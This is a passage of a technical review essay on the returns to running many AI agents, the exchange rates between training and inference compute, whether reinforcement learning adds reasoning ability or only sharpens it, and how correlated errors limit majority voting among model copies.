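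Khailo (2026), in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, thinks that extra agents can reduce total output, whereas under Amdahl's law they only help less and less. Khailo, a programmer with 30 years' experience, went from about 14,000 lines of code a month by hand to more than 70,000 with about four agents, and estimates that with eight he would produce about 67,000. Output would fall like this only if some overhead grew faster than the number of agents. That overhead could come from keeping every agent's work consistent with every other's, since four agents form 6 pairs and eight form 28. The estimate covers one person's projects, and lines of code are a crude measure even of output, so the turning point could be very different elsewhere.

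### Naam's case against swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam applies this scepticism to predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Many of these predictions depend on vast numbers of copies doing the research. Naam accepts that more agents add speed, because they can solve many problems sooner, but argues that they add much less "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve harder problems.

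Suppose a model can solve 900 of 1,000 research problems. A thousand copies, each given one problem, would get through the list in about the time one copy takes on one problem, and the same 100 would remain unsolved. Output per day would rise enormously, but the copies could not solve harder problems than the single model could. An intelligence explosion would probably require solving some of the 100 unsolved problems, so Naam wants to know what happens when many agents work on them.

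Naam's distinction between output and judgement is less sharp when a verifier is available. With enough independent attempts, copies can solve some problems that a single attempt would almost never solve, and a proof checker could identify the correct solution. No such check exists for a choice between research programmes, so the distinction is more convincing there.

His evidence comes from experiments that measured how well groups of different sizes solved harder problems. He compares their results with the returns assumed in studies that predict an explosion. The results aren't directly comparable, so he rescales each curve to make its gain from one agent to ten equal one unit. He plots the curves up to 100 agents and then extends them to a billion. The experimental curves flatten early, some perhaps completely, while the assumed curves climb to values orders of magnitude higher.

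Two simple curves show why the gap becomes so large. If every tenfold increase in agents adds one unit of performance, the total gain is 2 units at 100 agents and 9 at a billion. If performance grows with the square root of the number of agents, the gain is about 4 units at 100 agents and about 14,600 at a billion. The curves are fairly close at 100 agents, so nearly all of the difference comes from extrapolating beyond that point.

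That makes Naam's conclusion for small groups stronger than his conclusion for a billion agents. A billion is ten million times larger than 100, and he acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. Small groups may also be a poor guide to large ones. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but without a smaller run for comparison, that success doesn't show how performance changes with the number of agents.

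The rescaling hides how big the first gain was, so a group that improves from 10% to 60% and one that improves from 10% to 12% both gain one unit. It also puts a ceiling on any test scored as a percentage. If one agent solves 40% of the problems and ten solve 60%, a perfect score is only 3 units above the start, however capable a larger group might be. Research has no maximum score, so a flat curve on such a test could be partly due to the test's ceiling.

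Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI. By his account, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens per experiment therefore rose about 78-fold. If each doubling of token use went with the same percentage rise in experiments, that rise was about 7%.

Naam's figures cast doubt on even the modest claim that more computing adds output, at least if output is measured in experiments. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips a laboratory can spare for them, which more tokens can't increase. The figures are weaker evidence about judgement than about the volume of research, because they don't measure how good the experiments were. If researchers spent the additional tokens on deciding which ideas to test, the benefit would be in what they learned from each experiment, not in how many they ran.

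In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. More copies are one possible way to make up the shortfall, but he doubts that even billions of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He leaves open whether groups of agents could find new concepts, which he calls the harder question.

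Naam says he would revise his view if agents became much better at dividing problems among themselves. He treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment and makes predictions about it in advance. By his own reasoning, the strongest evidence against his view would be a large group of agents that keeps solving harder problems as it grows, without using a better model.

### The parallelisation penalty in research

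Growth economists have long modelled the waste in parallel research by assuming that N researchers working at once produce as much as N^λ researchers would if nobody got in anyone else's way. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1 there is no waste, and at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. Values in between describe researchers who duplicate each other's work or compete for the same discovery, which economists call "stepping on toes".

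Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a group with ten times as many AI agents performs like a single agent with three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match a single agent. Each wrote half as much as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2.

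Over large numbers, a penalty of this kind behaves quite differently from Amdahl's cap:

| Agents | Amdahl's law with 5% serial work | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 631 |

The figures are multiples of one agent's output. With λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents waste 99% of their effort but still produce 100 times as much as one agent, and the total keeps rising as more are added.

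The value of λ can decide whether a growth model predicts an explosion. In a simple version, the yearly progress of AI software is proportional to N^λ × A^φ. Here A is the current level of the software, and φ (phi) is lower the more each discovery makes the next one harder. If better software lets the same chips do the work of proportionately more researchers, N is proportional to A, and progress is proportional to A^(λ + φ). The percentage growth rate then rises over time if λ + φ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With φ at 0.4, for example, the rate falls at λ = 0.5 and rises at λ = 0.7, so Ord's range includes both outcomes. He had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an explosion less likely.

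Like Naam, Ord favours using a group of agents mainly because it saves time, and he finds that a single agent makes better use of the same number of tokens. They differ over what happens as the group grows, since Naam thinks the gains on harder problems may stop altogether. Ord's comparison of four agents with one is also limited evidence for a claim about thousands. Because he measures a group by the token budget of an equally good single agent, his λ can't show that adding agents improves judgement unless longer thinking does.

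Human science provides a longer but messier record. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz reports, from his own unpublished count, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances unchanged. Taken at face value, that implies a λ near zero. Other commenters reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says that a fairly simple first experiment won a Nobel Prize and each later one was much harder. Goetz's reading also seems to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which the same commenter doubts.

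These explanations are hard to tell apart by counting discoveries, and they have different consequences for AI. If researchers mostly get in each other's way, a better mind would help where more copies would not. If the remaining problems are harder, better minds would also need more effort to make each advance, and the slowdown is not evidence that adding researchers is a poor substitute for having better ones.

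Some researchers think the comparison with crowded human institutions underrates groups of agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect that societies of agents may exceed the abilities of any one model, and Evans and colleagues expect much the same. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a scientist's friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, counters that groups can also be collectively stupid. Vinge, somewhere in between, thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of minds, but one with "some very competent components".

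The penalty may also shrink as models improve. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to design organisations of agents as carefully as companies, but he now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that gives this view some support. Most models did badly when four agents had to pool their evidence, but the company's Mythos 5 usually succeeded. If Mollick is right, Naam's curves will apply only for a time. But the improvement would come from a better-trained model, because adding copies of the old one would not change its λ.

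## The view that training sets the limit

If agents cooperate well only once a developer has trained a better model, training may matter more than longer thinking or extra copies. Some researchers think a model's weights determine what it can do, and that inference compute only brings out abilities it gained in training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of reasoning models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They think these models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". A base model has had only pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text.

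Taken literally, the claim is almost impossible to test, because a language model gives nearly every text some small probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A more useful version is that inference compute is a limited substitute for training at any realistic budget. Researchers can test this by measuring how much extra inference compute makes up for a given cut in training.

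### An exchange rate in a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate between training compute and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Each network guides a search through possible future moves. The search covered 64 positions during training. Jones then varied that number from 1 to 512 and measured how playing strength changed.

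On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search at the same strength. Jones had thought of inference compute as much less demanding than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how much the program will be used. Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of compute and each move takes 1 unit. A version with a tenth of the training takes 100,000 units to train, but needs 15 units per move to play as well. The two versions use the same total compute after (1,000,000 − 100,000) / (15 − 1) moves, or about 64,000. For fewer moves than that, training less and searching more saves compute.

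Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search can replace training changes with playing strength. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong ones needed about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, larger networks could no longer replace extra search. In Hex, at least, too little inference compute can therefore also set the limit.

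### Exchange rates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated rates for language models, from techniques such as written reasoning and repeated attempts:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
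| Tasks with cheap checks and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last kind of exchange only in programming and formal proofs. Despite its poor terms, it can be practical because a single answer takes very little compute next to training. By their rule of thumb, an answer takes roughly the square root of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations would use about 10^12 per answer, so even a million times as much comes to 10^18, a millionth of the training compute. That is practical for an operator with one very valuable question, but not for a company answering millions of questions a day.

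More recent measurements give similar rates. MIRI compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens, or 14 times as many. That is below MIRI's general figure of 25 times, and the increase in compute may be smaller still, since a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute.

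The MIRI data also support the view that training sets a limit. In every period, performance levelled off at some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Models from different companies differ in more than training compute, but two that OpenAI released together show the same pattern. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b and scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained at least as much per token on tau2-bench, a test of tool use.

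### A small model with more time against a large one

A single exchange rate can hide big differences between easy and hard questions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined those differences by testing a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They ran the model 2,048 times on each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often it succeeded.

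The researchers spent extra inference compute in two ways. In one, they trained the model to revise its earlier answers. In the other, they trained a second model to score each step of a solution, and used the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Easy problems gained most from revising a single answer many times, and hard ones from a mixture of revisions and new attempts. Choosing the best method for each difficulty group gave the same accuracy as plain best-of-k with as little as a quarter of the compute.

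Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one about 14 times as large that answered each problem once, giving both the same total compute. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and having it write I tokens takes about 2NI. A model 14 times as large, trained on the same text, multiplies both costs by 14. If the small model gets the same total, it has this much left for inference after paying for its own training:

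14 × (6ND + 2NI) − 6ND = 78ND + 28NI

Dividing by 2NI, the small model's original inference compute, gives 14 + 39 × D/I, the multiple of that compute it can now use per question. If developers expect the model to write 0.16 tokens over its lifetime per training token, it can use about 258 times as much compute per question. If they expect 22 tokens per training token, the multiple falls to about 16, because the larger model's training compute is divided among far more answers.

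On easy and medium problems the small model usually did better, especially when the expected use was light. On the hardest problems the larger model was generally better, and extra inference compute made very little difference, probably because the small model rarely produced a right answer and so there was little worth revising or selecting. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

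The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. The larger model got no extra thinking time, and its developers had used the additional training compute only to make it larger, not to train it on more text. Snell and colleagues also didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to estimate how hard each problem was. On the other hand, the search methods were early ones. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found settings in which a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a similar set of problems. The best method varied greatly with the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem.

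### Training a model for many attempts

These comparisons use models that have already been trained. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each question. A common rule, named after the language model Chinchilla, is to use about 20 training tokens for each weight. The rule gets the best predictions from a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. A smaller model needs less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same inference compute.

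Roberts and colleagues held the training and inference budgets fixed. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the best model under the Chinchilla rule had 455 million weights, and the inference budget allowed it about two attempts per question. The best alternative had 37 million weights and about 12 times as much training text, and the same budget allowed it about 27 attempts. The small model got at least one attempt right on 49.9% of questions, compared with 27.3% for the larger one. Small models with extra training text also did better on the other seven tasks, and they kept their advantage after further training on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it.

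All of these models had fewer than a billion weights, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell. The result also depends on pass@k, and someone who wants the last word of a passage can't tell which of 27 guesses is correct. For a decision that nobody can check, the larger model's single guess could easily be better. Still, the result weakens the idea that inference merely uses what training produced, because the best way to train a model depends on how people will run it.

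### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Yue and colleagues tested whether a base model still sets the limit after reinforcement learning, the method that turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. They compared several base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

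A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60% of attempts and B in none. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

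The training method makes such losses plausible. If the model makes eight attempts at problem B during training, all eight fail about 92% of the time, which leaves no success to reinforce. Training on other problems can also make the model less likely to try the unusual approach that B needs. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates on approaches that already worked fairly often.

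Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were guessing. They read the reasoning behind one base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in a school mathematics test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Finally, a base model assigned high probability to the reasoning that its trained counterpart wrote, though that comparison covered only two problems.

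They do not think all training has this limit. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text written by a stronger one. A distilled model in their tests beat its base model at every number of attempts, using new ability it had gained from the stronger model.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, it can greatly improve decisions. When no verifier exists, the success rate on a single attempt matters much more than pass@256, and reinforcement learning raised that rate in Yue and colleagues' tests. A company that asks a model which experiment to run would be better off with the version trained by reinforcement learning.

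### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

A falling pass@k can also hide gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a small mathematics model had failed 256 times in a row and tracked them through reinforcement learning. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve an even larger number of other problems. The losses came from continuing to train on problems the model already solved some of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

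Such training works only by making the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers. A refined version raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more of the test's 30 problems. On the three other tests, its score was equal to the base model's or less than half a point higher. These results are fairly good evidence that the losses can be avoided, but weaker evidence that the gains are large.

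Artificial tasks give cleaner evidence of new abilities, because researchers control what the model saw in pre-training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pre-trained model could not in practice solve the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced real gains only on tasks that were difficult but not out of reach, and only when pre-training had left room for improvement.

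One possible explanation is that improving individual steps can make a whole solution possible. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It would solve the problem in about 6 of every million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning builds complex reasoning out of simpler tasks the model can already do. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improved old one seems largely a matter of definition, but either way the model can regularly solve problems it almost never solved before.

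The model may need some examples of combining steps before this works. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts when earlier training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the parts separately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provided the missing starting point through a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

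Another common reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models hadn't trained for long enough. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning produced solutions the base model could not find. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested such claims differently, by comparing 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Yang separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the token budget, giving right answers more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts.

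The third source never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems, even though a problem counted as new after only eight failures. That low bar makes the result harder to dismiss. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these apparent gains held up. For the one model of the 20 that came from the prolonged-training project, the whole gain on physics came from finishing more often within the token limit used in its training. However, the starting models had already learned reasoning from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

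### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had extended the dispute to agents, with mixed results. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 base models with the finished versions their developers released, on three tests of multi-step tool use. They gave the base models simple software for calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished version. However, the finished version solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved none on every attempt.

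In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base model gained more from up to 128 attempts than the finished model did. But Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' thinking mode in the main comparison, so those models ran without the long reasoning their developers had trained them to do. The finished models had also gone through other kinds of training, so it is hard to say how much reinforcement learning contributed.

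*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do. The version trained with reinforcement learning did better than the earlier version at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, it reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the earlier version. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version could not, and failed on only one that the earlier version solved.

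*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task. That fits most of the evidence. Reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability when the model already succeeds fairly often, and it can extend what the model can solve when success is rare but possible. When the model never succeeds, it usually needs help from another source. Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can solve, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions, so neither side can settle the matter with pass@k curves alone.

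### The price of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, who estimated how much parallel agents waste, separately objects that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. On OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy rose only about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute as with inference compute, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

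Ord attributes this partly to how little information each attempt provides. In pre-training, the model predicts every token, so 10,000 tokens of text give it 10,000 chances to learn. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then be marked only right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Early increases may be feasible because the starting budget is small, but each tenfold increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

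In Chen and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the same training problems. New problems might have taught the model more, and one chart for one model is weak evidence for a general law. The comparison also leaves out that a developer pays for training once, while someone pays for longer thinking on every question. For a model that answers billions of questions, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning could cost less than 100 times as much inference.

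### Search and training as a loop

Much of the compute used in reinforcement learning goes to inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) therefore distinguishes inference compute that improves a released model's answers from inference compute that a developer uses during training. AlphaZero shows how much inference during training can achieve.

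AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to select which lines of play to examine, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays that move and continues the game against itself to the end. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its first choices closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.

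Suppose the network gives a strong move only a 10% probability, but the search finds that the move wins and raises its probability to 70%. Training on that result might raise the network's own probability for the move to 40%. The next search starts from this better estimate, so it can use its 64 positions to examine what happens after the move. It finds further improvements, and the network is trained on those too. In Jones's experiments, this loop took a network from random play to perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board in just under three hours on one graphics card, without any human games.

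This complicates the claim that training sets the limit. The finished Hex network got its intuition from training, but search produced the training data. Developers can also move a limit that inference compute runs into today by training the next model on the results. Snell and colleagues suggested training language models on the answers they produce with extra inference compute. MIRI found that the cost of running one standard set of tests had been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such training data much cheaper to produce. It could not tell from public data whether companies were both generating this data and training new models on it.

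The loop needs a verifier. The rules serve as one in Hex, and mathematics and programming often have one too. A model that trained on its own unchecked forecasts might only become more confident in its mistakes, so success in Hex is little evidence of how well the loop would train judgement.

A developer still has to divide its compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers the simple case in which a tenfold increase in one makes up for a tenfold cut in the other. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then switch to 10 units of each and get the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if making up for a tenfold cut in training takes a 10^α-fold increase in inference, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + 1). Jones's estimate of a 15-fold increase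 makes α about 1.18 and the training share 54%, and MIRI's figure of 25-fold makes the share 58%. On either figure, a company that put nearly all its compute into training, or nearly all into inference, would need more in total for the same performance.

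## Whether copies of a model make the same mistakes

A company can spend inference compute on running many copies of a model and combining their answers. The classic argument for combining answers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who analysed majority decisions in 1785. His result requires voters to make their mistakes independently, and copies with the same weights are unlikely to do that.

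### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is right. Suppose each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) always makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

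Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

By the same theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each voter is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right 35.2% of the time with three voters and about 2% of the time with 101. The voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If 101 voters with 60% accuracy all followed the same newspaper's advice, they would all vote the same way, and the majority would be right 60% of the time.

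### What a thousand copies are worth

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and voting as one. The correlation between two voters' errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose n copies each estimate a quantity, each copy's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

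The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.3, 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent copies. A million copies would also be equivalent to about 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

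*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes. Here the formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies, which isn't enough to determine how often the majority is correct. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group of voters grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Two hypothetical models that answer yes-or-no questions can have the same correlation between their copies' errors but gain different amounts from a majority vote. Model A is right in 90% of attempts on half the questions and in 60% on the other half. Model B is right in 82.5% of attempts on four-fifths of the questions and in 45% on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 75%, and for both the errors of two copies correlate at 0.12, so by that measure any number of copies is equivalent to at most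 about 8 independent copies. Yet with enough copies, A's majority is right on every question, while B's is right on only 80%.

### Bias and variance

A model's bias on a question is its average error over many attempts, and its variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's estimates average 130, with a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error of one estimate is 30² + 20² = 1,300, or a typical error of about 36. Averaging the estimates of 100 copies lowers the mean squared error to 30² + 20²/100 = 904 and the typical error to about 30. Averaging reduces only the variance, so adding more copies can't bring the typical error below 30.

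Copies of a model can work independently and still make the same mistakes, because each samples its answers at random from the same distribution. If that distribution is centred on a wrong answer, the copies' answers will cluster around it. Across many questions, this shared bias makes their errors correlated.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the error that copies of a model share from the error that varies between copies. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Once they subtracted a model's average error on each question, the errors of its copies were essentially uncorrelated. But for the median model, that average error accounted for 91% of the variation in error across questions. Averaging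 the answers of thirty copies therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model, and by 5.4% at most. If the same answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging thirty of them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Part of the bias came from all 15 models overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, which pulled their estimates towards about two million. The models had at most 72 billion weights and ran without long reasoning, so stronger models would probably make smaller errors. It's less clear that bias would make up a smaller share of those errors.

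In classification tasks, one model's repeated ratings of the same item are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the instructions. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

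### Why more votes can help and then hurt

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, traced the rise and fall in GPT-3.5's voting accuracy to a mix of questions, some where the model favours the right answer and others where it favours a wrong one.

For example, suppose 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, and the model gets them right in 85% of attempts. The other 40% are hard, and it gets them right in 40% of attempts. A single answer to each question gives an accuracy of 67%. A majority vote over five answers gives 71%, because accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly. With more votes, accuracy on the easy questions can rise only slightly further, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. With 101 votes, overall accuracy is about 61%, lower than with a single answer.

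Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the same split in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, which tested four small models on seven sets of questions with up to 128 votes. The models got some questions right every time and others wrong every time. On most of the rest, accuracy either rose towards 100% or fell towards zero as votes were added. The gains usually outweighed the losses, so voting still helped overall.

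*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. A vote among 32 answers was more accurate than a single answer in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but used roughly 32 times as many tokens. In another version, the 32 copies shared the opening of one line of reasoning and branched off where the model was least confident. This version's accuracy was within about 3 points of the ordinary vote's in seven of the nine combinations, which suggests that starting from scratch gave the copies little extra independence.

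Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports that voting over five responses raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. This is weak evidence that voting harms strong models, because 78% is surprisingly low for either model on such easy problems, and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 98% on the same set. Mehta's software took the last number in a response when it found no clearly marked answer, which may have caused some of the errors.

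### Whether different models make different mistakes

If copies share mistakes because they share weights, an operator could combine different models instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared existing results from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of results, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

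Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting to anyone, including people. For a majority vote, though, it makes little difference whether the agreement comes from similar training or from a tempting option.

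Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They divided this excess by its largest possible value. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of five-option questions would agree on 65% of them: 64% where both are right and 1% where both pick the same wrong option. If two models with that accuracy agree on 79%, their score is (79 − 65)/(100 − 65) = 0.4. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

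In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

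Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. By the same formula, ten people were equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent judges across three such datasets. People therefore also share mistakes, but less than these models do.

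When the models in a group differ in accuracy, the weaker ones can also outvote the strongest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

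Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared copies of one model with different models of similar accuracy. The copies' errors correlated at 0.80 and the different models' errors at 0.42. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from copies of one model. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

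| Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number of voices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model (Josef Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
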